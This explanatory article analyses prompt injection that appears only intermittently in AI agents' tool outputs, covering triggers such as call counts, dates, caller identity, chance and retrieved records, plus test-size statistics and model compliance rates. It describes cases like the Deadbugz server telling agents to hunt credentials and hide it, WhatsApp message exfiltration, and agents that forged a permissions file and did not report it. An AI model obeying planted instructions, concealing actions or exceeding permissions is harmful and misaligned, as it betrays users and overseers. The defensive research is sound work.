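# Detecting prompt injection that appears only intermittently in the tool outputs of AI agents

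## Prompt injection through tool outputs

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are language models that can act through other software as well as write text. The attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. The agent may then follow those instructions instead of, or in addition to, the user's. The attacker needs no access to the user or to the conversation between user and agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs to be able to place content somewhere the agent will look.

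An injection is intermittent if the tool returns the planted instructions, called the payload, in only some of its responses. This makes the injection much harder to find. Someone can test the tool, see only clean responses and approve it. A monitor that watches the tool afterwards has to find a few bad responses among many good ones.

### How a tool's text reaches the model

A language model on its own only produces text. To use a tool, such as a program that searches a database or sends an email, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives its arguments. Ordinary software around the model runs the call. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes how the software then adds the result, called the tool output, to the model's context, which is the text the model receives at its next step. *AttriGuard* (2026)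 describes this process as a loop in which the context at each step contains the user's task and the history of the interaction so far, and which ends when the model writes a response without a tool call.

So a tool output from the second step is still in front of the model at the ninth. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) has a compact way of writing this down. Let T be the user's task, Cᵢ the i-th tool call, Oᵢ the output it returned, and M the model. Then the next call is

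Cₜ₊₁ = M(T, (C₁, O₁), …, (Cₜ, Oₜ)).

If an attacker has altered Oₜ, the model receives the altered text as input along with the user's task, and its next call can serve the attacker. An injected instruction can change which tool the model picks, what arguments it supplies, or how it interprets the results of earlier calls. Developers mark untrusted text and train models to treat it as data, but the mark is just more input, and the training works only most of the time. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) traces prompt injection to the model's inability to reliably distinguish authoritative instructions from untrusted content.

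Developers once had to connect each tool to each agent by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, gives agents a common way to discover and call tools that separate servers offer. It has spread quickly, with close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) uses a flight booking to explain the parts. The host is the assistant the user talks to, and it contains the model and an MCP client. The server is the booking system, with tools for searching flights, choosing seats and paying. The client requests a list of the tools, calls the flight search, and returns the options to the host, where the model turns them into an answer.

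The server's text enters the context at two points in that exchange. When the client requests the list of tools, the server sends their definitions, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a format for the arguments. When the client makes a call, the server sends a tool output. Either can contain a payload, and a definition can change after the user has approved the server. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) documents a campaign in which a definition changed after three tool calls.

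The current Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), recommends that clients validate tool results before passing them to the model. A tool may also declare an output schema, which describes the shape its results should have, so that the client can check them against it. This check can catch a word in a field meant for a temperature, but not a sentence addressed to the agent in a field meant for free text. Error messages can also carry injected instructions, because clients are supposed to show them to the model so that it can fix a bad argument and try again.

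### From planted text to unwanted action

In a hypothetical case, a purchasing clerk tells an agent to find a supplier who can deliver 500 steel bolts by Friday and to draft the order. The agent calls a supplier-lookup tool with the part and the date. The tool returns three records, each with a price, a delivery time and a notes field. The notes in the second record contain an instruction for AI assistants to email the supplier and request a printed catalogue for the buyer's office.

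The agent has now read the payload, which is called an exposure. Nothing has happened to the clerk yet. The model writes its next step with both the clerk's request and the supplier's sentence in its context. It might draft the order and ignore the sentence, or mention the odd note to the clerk and wait for an answer. If it calls its email tool and requests the catalogue, the exposure is also a hijack, which means the agent acted on the payload. It may well draft the order correctly afterwards, so the clerk has no reason to suspect anything. The harm here is only an unwanted catalogue, but a different sentence in the same field could make the agent send the clerk's price list to a competitor in the same way.

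A test may produce no hijacks because the tool returned no payload, or because the agent ignored the payloads it received. In the second case, a different agent, or the same one after a model update, might follow them. Counting hijacks alone does not distinguish these cases. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, uses a judge model that first checks whether the planted text appears anywhere in a recorded run, and only then looks at what the agent did. A run in which the agent never opened the poisoned document is therefore not counted as resistance. Among runs without the attacked action, the benchmark has separate labels for agents whose reasoning never mentions the injection and agents that notice the conflict and hand the decision to the user.

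The distinction between exposure and hijack also holds inside the model, whose activations can carry information about an injection even when the agent obeys it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of eight models to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next. On attacks and tasks absent from their training data, the classifiers scored at least 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Yet one of the eight models, Qwen3-8B, carried out the attack in 47.2% of cases in the harder settings.

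An agent may also act on an injection some time after reading it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed agents' runs up to the step where the agent first read an injection, then let the runs continue. Among the runs in a simulated banking environment that ended in compliance, only 29% made the harmful tool call in the same step. In the rest, the call came later, possibly after harmless calls to other tools.

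### Who writes the text

A tool's operator can put a payload in its output, since the operator's code writes the response. So can anyone who has broken into the operator's systems or slipped altered code into the package. Errico and colleagues treat both as supply-chain adversaries, and include the rug pull, in which a server is harmless until users have adopted it and then becomes malicious. Users often can't inspect the code in advance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports an analysis by the security vendor Ox Security in which 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled, where no outsider could verify what code was running.

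In the remaining route, a third party writes the payload into data that a correctly working tool passes on. Errico and colleagues give the example of a customer who writes instructions into a support ticket, which the company's agent then fetches along with the other tickets. Invariant Labs built an example on GitHub, the code-hosting site, where anyone may file an issue against a public repository. An attacker files an issue containing a payload, and when the repository's owner later has an agent read the issues, the GitHub tool works as intended and returns the payload with them.

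Planted text of this sort is already on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes scans by Google and the security firm Forcepoint that found pranks, attempts to steal access keys and, in one case, a complete PayPal transaction written out for any agent able to make payments. Google's count of malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

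The supplier in the invented case is a third party with a commercial motive, and *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar attack. The attacker is a provider who controls only the text about its own product and knows nothing about the user. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models, including GPT-5, took turns playing the customer. The planted text raised the share of customers who authorised the provider's product in every combination tested, by an average of 33.7 to 77.4 percentage points depending on the environment. The size of the effect may not carry over from simulated customers to real ones. The attack would still pose a problem for detection, because the agent's recommendation could be factually accurate and within its permissions, with no stray email or payment for a monitor to catch.

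Attackers differ in how much control they have over when a payload appears. A tool's operator sees every request, which under the current version of MCP includes the calling client's name and version, and can decide each time whether to add the payload. Someone who has left a payload in a database comment can't make that choice, because the text appears whenever a query retrieves it. A third party who runs a web page that a legitimate tool fetches is somewhere in between, and can serve different pages to different visitors. All three cases look the same to someone testing the tool, because the payload appears only some of the time.

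### The exposure rate and the compliance rate

An intermittent injection's exposure rate, *p*, is the share of a tool's responses that carry a payload. Its compliance rate, *q*, is the share of those exposures in which the agent carries out the planted instructions. If sessions call the tool *N* times in a month, the expected totals are *Np* exposures and *Npq* hijacks.

Suppose that agents call the supplier-lookup tool 10,000 times a month, once per session, that 2% of its responses carry a payload, and that the agent obeys 10% of the time. Then:

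- 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 exposures a month
- 200 × 0.10 = 20 hijacks a month

The agent does not act on the injection in the other 180 exposures, and the remaining 9,800 responses are clean. These numbers are hypothetical and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The example also assumes, for simplicity, one call per session, so the number of poisoned responses equals the number of exposed sessions.

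Published attack success rates fall both above and below a *q* of 10%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 5, which are no successes in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a more general test. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites success rates of 50–80% against production coding agents. All of these rates come from deliberate tests, where the attacks may be better or worse than those a given tool will encounter in use. There is even less evidence for *p*,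 since a count of poisoned web pages is not enough to estimate how often a particular tool will return one.

*q* also depends on how compliance is defined. Jia and colleagues scored the same banking runs under two definitions. Qwen3-8B without its reasoning mode complied in 48% of runs when they counted any harmful call containing the attacker's account number or address, and in 34% when they counted only runs that fully achieved the attacker's goal. A transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line counts only under the looser definition. That definition is more useful for protecting users because such a transfer is still a hijack.

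The rate *q* is also not a fixed property of the agent. A rate of 10% could mean that the agent almost always obeys in one situation out of ten and almost never in the others, or that it has a 10% chance of obeying at each exposure, whatever the situation. Jia and colleagues distinguished these cases by rerunning the agent many times from the same point. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B was close to the first case. Differences between situations accounted for 91% of the variance in outcomes, and rerunning the same situation mostly gave the same result. With reasoning on, that share fell to 62%. In the worst case, two runs of the same task disagreed 35% of the time. A single trial with a known payload is therefore weak evidence of how a reasoning agent will behave. For an agent that does not reason, varying the task is more informative than repeating one trial.

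The same 20 hijacks could also come from quite different attacks. If *p* is 0.2% and the agent always obeys, the month contains only 20 poisoned responses. If *p* is 20% and *q* is 1%, it contains 2,000, which gives a scanner that reads tool outputs a hundred times as many chances to detect the attack. A monitor that watches only the agent's actions has 20 chances in both cases. The defender can lower *q* by choosing a more resistant model, but *p* depends mostly on whoever planted the text, or on luck.

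Tests of the supplier-lookup tool as described can miss the payload. If the payload appears at random, ten trial calls will all contain no payload about four times in five, and if it appears only under a condition the tester never meets, the tests will never find it. Monitoring for hijacks will produce mostly false alerts, because attacks are rare. A monitor that wrongly flags just 1% of harmless sessions will raise about 100 false alarms a month, compared with 20 correct alerts if it catches every real hijack.

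## What decides when the payload appears

Tools that behave quite differently can have the same average exposure rate of 2%. One tool might have a 2% chance of adding the payload to each response. Another might add it to every response for one caller in fifty, and a third to every response during about fourteen hours of the month. A tester who keeps calling the first tool will eventually see the payload, but even ten thousand calls to the others may return only clean responses if the tester uses the wrong account or calls on the wrong day.

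The trigger condition determines whether a given response carries the payload. It can be the number of calls, a date or software update, the caller's identity, chance, or the record or page that the tool retrieves. An attacker can combine several of these.

### A count of calls

The Deadbugz campaign of August 2026 used a call count to trigger its payload. Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, describes an MCP server named productivity-suite with two working tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. The server counted each client's tool calls in memory. After a client's third call, the server changed its answers to that client's later requests for the list of tools or for a prompt (a ready-made instruction that an MCP server can offer alongside its tools). The new text told the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to hide the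 search from the user.

The Deadbugz payload came in tool definitions and prompts, not in ordinary tool results. Someone who scanned only the formatted and summarised text would have found no payload, however many calls they made. Deadbugz is good evidence that attackers use call counts, but not of intermittent tool output. An attacker could use the same counter to control when a payload appears in a tool's results.

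The campaign tried to spread the server through pull requests, proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse. A single GitHub account opened 23 of them in 74 minutes on the evening of 10 August, all to unrelated AI and developer-tool projects. Seventeen added the remote server's address to a project's MCP configuration, four pointed the configuration at a hidden Python file on the user's machine, and two submitted the server to directories or listings. When Fogel reviewed them, 19 were closed and four were still open. None had been merged through GitHub's merge mechanism, but that check would not reveal whether a maintainer had copied a change in by hand. Fogel does not report any agent carrying out the instructions.

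A tester who stops after two calls will miss a server like this. A tester who makes fifty calls but fetches the list of tools only once, at the start, will also miss it, because the altered definitions arrive only when the client asks again. The server counts each client separately, so a hundred short tests will miss it too if each connects as a new client. Detecting it takes a single long session with repeated requests for the definitions and prompts.

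Deadbugz would leave two different definitions of the same tool in the client's logs, with at least three tool calls before the second. A client that stores a fingerprint of each definition at approval can detect the change automatically. If a server applied such a call counter to its tool outputs instead, each client would get clean responses up to a certain call and poisoned ones after it. An investigator who reconnected as a new client would start again at zero and get clean responses.

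Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated a similar delay sixteen months earlier, counting launches instead of calls. The attacker's server offers a tool that returns a random fact of the day, and the user approves it. The second time the server starts, it supplies a new description with instructions to send the user's WhatsApp messages and chat history to the attacker's number. The agent does this through a separate, trusted WhatsApp tool. A tester who installs the server, tries it and removes it in one sitting never reaches the second launch. The evidence is also easy to miss because the agent doesn't have to call the attacker's tool. If it doesn't, the trace contains only calls to the trusted tool, and the payload is in a tool definition that many logs do not keep.

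### A date or a software update

The counterfeit postmark-mcp package turned malicious through an update in September 2025. Postmark is a service for sending email, and an unrelated developer had published the package under the name of Postmark's official MCP library on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, the first fifteen versions did only what they claimed. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added code that copied every email to the developer's own server. Koi, the security firm that discovered this code, put the package's downloads at 1,500 a week.

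This was a backdoor in ordinary code, not a prompt injection, so it did not depend on the agent following instructions. But an update can deliver a prompt injection in the same way. A user who had tested any of the first fifteen versions would have been right to pass it, and would have been exposed after updating. Those versions were a short track record, however, since the first was released only two days before the malicious one, according to iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found*.

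A test run before the change can't reveal it, however large the test is, so a recent small test may be more useful than an old large one. Changes to a package are easier to investigate because the new version has its own number and anyone who kept the old code can compare the two. The user can also refuse to update. If the server runs on its publisher's machines, as most did in Ox Security's analysis, the operator can change the server's behaviour without publishing anything, and the user's only evidence is whatever responses the client saved. With a date trigger, those responses show all affected clients starting to receive the payload at about the same time, whereas with a call counter each client starts receiving it after a set number of its own calls, such as three or ten.

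The change can be temporary. Invariant Labs point out that their server could attack only during a very short time window, or only a chosen group of users. A retest of the tool after the window closes finds nothing wrong.

Some payloads appear only after a quick scan would have finished. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement with 24 injection attempts on one page, aimed at AI systems that review advertisements. Some of the instructions were encoded, and a script decoded them in the visitor's browser after a timed delay. A tester who downloads the page's source gets the encoded text and may not recognise it, but can see the agent's version by loading the page in a browser and waiting. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad checker in real use.

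### The caller's identity

A web server can use information it receives about a visitor, before sending a page, to serve different content to different visitors. This is called cloaking, and search-engine spammers used it long before AI agents existed. JFrog's *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents* lists several ways to recognise an agent. Browser automation software leaves detectable settings behind. Agents fill in forms instantly and without natural mouse movements, and their requests often come from data-centre network addresses.

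JFrog built a mock website that served people a harmless page but served agents one that demanded a secret key from the user's machine as a form of login. Help Net Security's *Stealthy attack serves poisoned web pages only to AI agents* reports that the attack succeeded in all cases, against agents running on Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither account gives the number of trials, and all three models date from 2025, so this is weak evidence of how often a current agent would comply. But the cloaking does not depend on the model, so a more resistant agent would still receive the poisoned page.

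A server can also use a much cruder switch that checks only the user-agent header, the line in each web request that names the caller's software. SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) tested this by putting five invented résumés online and having Atlas, OpenAI's browser, score the candidates. People and agents got the same page for four of them, but for the fifth, Natalie Carter, agents got a version with inflated titles and added leadership claims. Atlas gave her 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that people see, she scored 26 and came last, while the other four scores did not change.

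SPLX served false facts rather than planted instructions, so a scanner that looks for instructions would have had nothing to flag. The same rule could just as easily serve a payload. Choosing when to serve one is even simpler for an MCP server, because the client identifies itself and the server may also know which customer's account is calling.

Making more calls does not help with this trigger if they all come from the same place. A security team that tests a tool from its own network, with a scanning client and a test account, may never resemble the users the attacker wants to reach. Similarly, an analyst who opens the suspicious page in an ordinary browser after an alert gets the clean version, but this does not show that the alert was false. The saved tool output in the agent's trace may be the defender's only copy of the payload. Across many traces, the exposures will cluster on one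 client, account or network, so it helps to record those details with every response and to compare responses between callers.

### Chance

A server can also send the payload at random. The attacker then can't control who receives it, but nobody can reproduce it on demand, and a user who reports a strange response may get a normal one when they repeat the request. Randomness can also come from outside the attacker's code. If a service spreads its requests evenly over fifty machines and an attacker has altered one of them, about 2% of responses will carry the payload.

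Monperrus, in *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026), tested random selection on a live website. From 12 to 23 April 2026, pages on the site carried one of three injected prompts, chosen at random and written in white text one pixel high. Each prompt told agents to send the prompt's number and their own name to a particular web address. The address received 48 outside requests. Eleven of these included a prompt number, although the experiment's second table gives ten. None included both a prompt number and a real agent name.

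It is doubtful whether any model obeyed the prompts. OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, sent prompt numbers but left the name blank or returned the placeholder unchanged. A program that only collects addresses from web pages and visits them could do the same, and Monperrus interpreted several requests from another crawler, Bytespider, this way. The three prompts drew three, two and six requests, far too few to rank them.

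Every page carried one of the prompts, so the experiment also did not test a rare payload. The exposure rate was 100% for injections in general and about 33% for any particular prompt. An unknown third party found the text and reported it to the site's hosting provider as a policy violation, and the experiment had to stop. A site that served a prompt on one visit in fifty would have given that person far fewer chances to find it.

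Repeating a call is a sound way to look for a random payload, though rarer payloads take more calls to find. In the logs, a random trigger appears as nearly identical requests, from the same client and in the same hour, that received different responses. This pattern doesn't prove that the trigger is random, because an unrecorded detail of the requests might explain the difference. In the case of the fifty machines, the missing detail is which machine answered.

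### The record or page retrieved

When a third party plants the payload, it usually appears only when a tool returns the data that contains it. Invariant Labs tested this in a second WhatsApp experiment, in which the attacker needed no malicious server and only had to send the victim a message. When the agent later used the trusted WhatsApp tool to list the user's chats, the tool output included the message, and the agent leaked the user's contacts. This attack was somewhat harder than the one through a tool description. The researchers had to make the message fit the format of the tool's output, and they suggest that models may give tool outputs less authority than descriptions.

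The payload in that case appears whenever the agent lists chats that include the attacker's message. With the supplier-lookup tool, it appears whenever a search returns the supplier with the planted note. Someone who tests the tool on sample data, or searches for copper pipe instead of steel bolts, will never retrieve that record. Making more calls or switching accounts will not help unless the tester also varies the queries. Testing on a copy of the real data is better still, because invented records contain only the text their author thought to include.

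This is the easiest trigger for an investigator to confirm, because the same query should return the same payload every time, to anyone with access to the record, until somebody edits or deletes the record. A trace that includes the query and the record's identifier is usually enough to find the source. However, if the tool returns only the newest items, the payload may drop out of its results within hours, even though the record still exists.

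### Conditions written into the payload

In some attacks the payload is always present, and its wording includes the condition for acting on it. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a malicious tool description with instructions to forward the conversation as soon as the user types a chosen phrase, which can be as ordinary as "thank you". The condition could also be sensitive data appearing, such as an access key or the name of an internal project. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* reports a public web page with instructions addressed to AI assistants and a note that human readers could ignore them.

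The exposure rate here is 100%, and the condition affects only the compliance rate. A tester can find the payload on a first reading of the tool's description, but may run the agent for weeks without seeing anything unusual if no test conversation includes the phrase. Saved definitions or outputs will contain the payload from the beginning, while the harmful actions will appear in only a few sessions, soon after the phrase or the sensitive data. A tool that passes a behavioural test should therefore still have its text read, and a tool whose text looks harmless should still have its behaviour tested, because it may be cloaking its responses.

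### What scans of the public web can measure

The largest measurements of injections in real use come from scans of web pages, which are better at finding permanent payloads than intermittent ones. Google searched monthly snapshots from Common Crawl, a public web archive whose snapshots each contain two to three billion pages. Its researchers matched common injection phrases, had the Gemini model judge whether each match was out of place in its document, and then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

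Google found the 32% rise in malicious cases by repeating this scan on several snapshots. It did not publish the number of cases, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The rise suggests growing interest among attackers, but it can't be used to calculate an exposure rate. Most of the injections appeared to be pranks or experiments by individual site owners.

Forcepoint's result gives examples but no rate. Sewani describes ten payloads that the company found on live sites by searching for a few stock phrases. The search would have missed any payload without those phrases. The ten include the $5,000 PayPal transaction, a command to delete what looks like a backup folder, a redirect to a site's administration page and a donation link. Some sites shared the same wording, which Sewani takes as a sign of organised tooling.

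In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts. An agent reading web pages at random would almost never encounter an injection, but one that often visits one of those hosts could encounter them regularly. About 81% of the injections came from the sites' own operators, who can decide what to serve to each visitor. The rest were in content posted by other people, such as job postings and comments.

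A static crawl will miss much of the content that a site serves only to some callers. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that Common Crawl would not capture a payload served only to specific AI agents. A crawler is an automated visitor, so the archive would still contain a payload that a site serves to every bot. But a site using a rule like SPLX's, which checks for the names of particular AI products, would serve Common Crawl the clean page. A single copy that contains a payload also can't show whether the page always carries it or carries it on only one visit in fifty.

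Repeat visits are informative but hard to interpret. When Khodayari and colleagues returned in January 2026 to the injections they had found in pages' HTML elements, about 34% were gone. The owners might have changed the pages, or the sites might have served different content to the researchers' automated browser. The researchers reloaded pages in an ordinary browser window and checked them by hand, which helps test the second explanation. This check does not rule out that a site served the payload to Common Crawl's crawler but withheld it from both browsers.

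They also checked older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from around the right date, 93% already contained an injection three months before the October crawl, and 66% contained one a year before. Many of these injections are evidently old text that nobody has removed. But the sample favours persistent injections, because it includes only pages that carried one on the day of the crawl, and pages that rarely carry one were likely to be missed.

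None of these studies measured how often the same source returns a payload on one request and a clean response on the next. Google, Forcepoint, Unit 42 and Khodayari and colleagues report the injections they found, and Fogel reports how the Deadbugz server behaved but not how many clients reached the third call. A tester planning a test can't get a value of *p* from these figures, so has to decide how rare a payload the test should be able to find.

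## How many test calls are enough, and under what conditions

If a payload appears at random, the number of test calls needed depends on how low an exposure rate the tester wants to detect, and how reliably.

### The detection formula and the rule of three

Suppose each response carries the payload with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier calls. Any one response is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* responses are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one exposure is the remainder:

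P(at least one exposure in *n* calls) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the supplier-lookup tool returns its payload on 2% of calls, a tester who makes 50 calls has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of never seeing it.

To find the size of test that catches the payload 95% of the time, set the formula equal to 0.95 and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

For 99%, replace 0.05 with 0.01.

| Exposure rate | Calls for a 95% chance of detection | Calls for a 99% chance |
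|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If a payload appears half as often, finding it takes about twice as many calls. Raising the chance of detection from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more calls.

The same calculation also gives the highest *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing in *n* calls. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so this limit is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 150 clean calls, the tester can rule out exposure rates above about 2%, and after 50, only rates above about 6%. The rule slightly overestimates the limit for very short tests, giving 30% after ten clean calls, where the exact figure is 26%.

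The rule of three applies to any run of trials without a failure. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool for fetching hotel reservations and a standing instruction never to fetch another hotel's data. When the user asked for another hotel's figures under a plausible pretext, no agent fetched them in 33 trials. The rule puts the failure rate below about 9%, and the paper's own interval, calculated slightly differently, goes up to 10%. Baig and colleagues note that passing a set of trials bounds the failure rate but doesn't show that failure is impossible.

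The 95% means that the test would catch a tool with that exposure rate 95 times in 100. The chance that a tool is safe after passing also depends on how common malicious tools are among those tested.

Even a sound bound of 2% allows up to 200 exposures a month at the supplier-lookup tool's 10,000 monthly calls. Ruling out more than one a month would take a bound of 0.01%, which requires 30,000 clean calls, or three months of the tool's normal traffic. Monitoring therefore has to find the rare payloads, because a test before approval can realistically rule out only common ones.

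### Testing the tool through the agent

One way to test a tool is to give the agent tasks that use it and check that the agent does nothing wrong. This detects a payload only when the tool returns it and the agent obeys it. If the tool returns the payload on a share *p* of calls and the agent obeys it a share *q* of the time, the test detects the attack on a share *pq* of calls. When *p* is 2% and *q* is 10%, that share is 0.2%, and a 95% chance of catching the attack takes about 1,500 calls, compared with 149 for a test that detects the payload in the tool's output. A tester who makes 149 calls and watches only the agent's behaviour has a 26% chance of catching the attack.

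A more resistant agent makes the problem worse. If it obeys only 1% of payloads, the test needs about 15,000 calls.

The tester should therefore save and inspect every response in full, whether or not the agent obeyed. That includes error messages, tool definitions and any fields that the agent's interface doesn't display. The agent's own summary isn't enough, because it can leave out what happened. In 12 of the trials that Baig and colleagues ran with a more restricted tool, agents got another hotel's data by forging the file that set their permissions, and none of them mentioned it in their answer to the user. The researchers found this in the tool server's log, which they used to judge each trial.

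Reading the responses takes the most time. At half a minute each, 149 responses take about 75 minutes, which one person can manage, but 3,000 take 25 hours. An automatic scanner is faster but will miss some payloads, so the test has to be larger. If a scanner detects 80% of payloads, the share of calls in which the test can detect one falls from 2% to 1.6%, and the test needs 186 calls instead of 149, still about an eighth as many as a test of behaviour alone would need.

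Inspecting the responses also lets the tester measure the two rates separately. Once a test has captured a payload, the tester can replay it to the agent repeatedly in an isolated environment, without waiting for the tool to return it again. About 30 replays without a hijack would put an upper bound of 10% on *q* for that payload and those tasks.

### Why one measurement of compliance isn't enough

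Baig and colleagues compared compliance between models by planting an instruction in a guest's note, which the reservation tool then returned along with the rest of the booking. The user had access to three hotels but was working on one, and a trial counted as a leak if the tool returned another hotel's data. With a tool that would serve any of the three, the results were:

| Model | Leaks after an injection in the tool output |
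|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions together) | 0 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 of 18 |

Gemini clearly obeyed more often than the others in this test, although 18 trials are too few to tell whether its rate is nearer 30% or 70%. The zeros are weak evidence of resistance, because an agent with a compliance rate of 10% would get through 13 trials without a leak about a quarter of the time.

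A low rate against one kind of attack is also weak evidence of a low rate against another. GPT-5.4-mini ignored all 18 injections in the tool output, but leaked in all 18 trials where the demand was in the user's message, presented as an official system directive. The three GPT-5.6 versions refused both kinds. Baig and colleagues report that their overall impression kept changing as they added models. The Claude results alone suggested that models could defend themselves well, the older GPT and Gemini results suggested the opposite, and the GPT-5.6 results then changed their impression of OpenAI's models again.

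They also corrected a mistake that a tester could easily repeat. They had first combined these trials with others in which the tool could not fetch another hotel's data. The combined leak rate made the models look more resistant, because some of the zeros came from the tool's restrictions. A tester who wants to measure *q* needs an isolated environment in which the harmful action can succeed, or at least a log of attempts.

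Larger benchmarks show similar differences. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the company's report on its tests of the model. In a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded 5.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9% against the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. Moving an agent from Sol to Luna would more than double an attacker's chances, even if its tools stayed the same. Anthropic published this comparison of its own models with its competitors', so independent results would be useful.

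The rate can also fall from one release to the next. On the same benchmark, The Decoder reports 5.5% after 15 attempts for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. But choosing a newer model doesn't always mean choosing a more resistant one, because companies often use small, cheap models for routine work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 is the most resistant Haiku yet but did worse on a Gray Swan benchmark than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use, where the agent looks at a screen and clicks.

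Compliance rates depend on the model, the setting and the safeguards, so a tester should measure the combination that will be in use. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, an older model, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time in a graphical environment with no added safeguards. In its Chrome extension, Anthropic measured a success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

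The wording of the payload can matter more than any of these. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to hijacking at the time. CAISI staff and British government testers wrote new attacks using some of the tasks in a simulated office, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments, so an attacker might not need to know much about the victim's setup.

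Testers can't get around this by developing payloads on a cheap model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. An automated search that queried GPT-5 directly did find working attacks, with a success rate of about 5%. If a test uses only stock payloads, its measured *q* is best read as a minimum.

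### What repeated attempts add

Most benchmarks give an attacker one attempt, but a malicious tool makes a new attempt every time it returns its payload. If an agent is exposed to the payload 200 times a month, the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds is closer to the real risk than the single-attempt success rate.

In an early example, CAISI tested five attack goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files. Trying each one 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the attack success rate on a Gray Swan benchmark also rose, from 4.7% after one attempt to 63% after 100.

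The last column below shows the success rate predicted by the detection formula, assuming that every attempt has the same chance of success and is independent of the others.

| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five attack goals | 57% | 80% after 25 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
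| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

Repetition raises the success rate in every row, but by less than the formula predicts, probably because the chance of success varies between situations. Some combinations of task and attack succeed almost at once, while others fail however often the attacker tries. In CAISI's test, a goal with a 10% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 25 independent attempts 93% of the time. The average was only 80%, which suggests that some goals were much harder to achieve. This fits what Jia and colleagues found when they reran agents from the same point, and is another reason to vary the task instead of repeating one trial.

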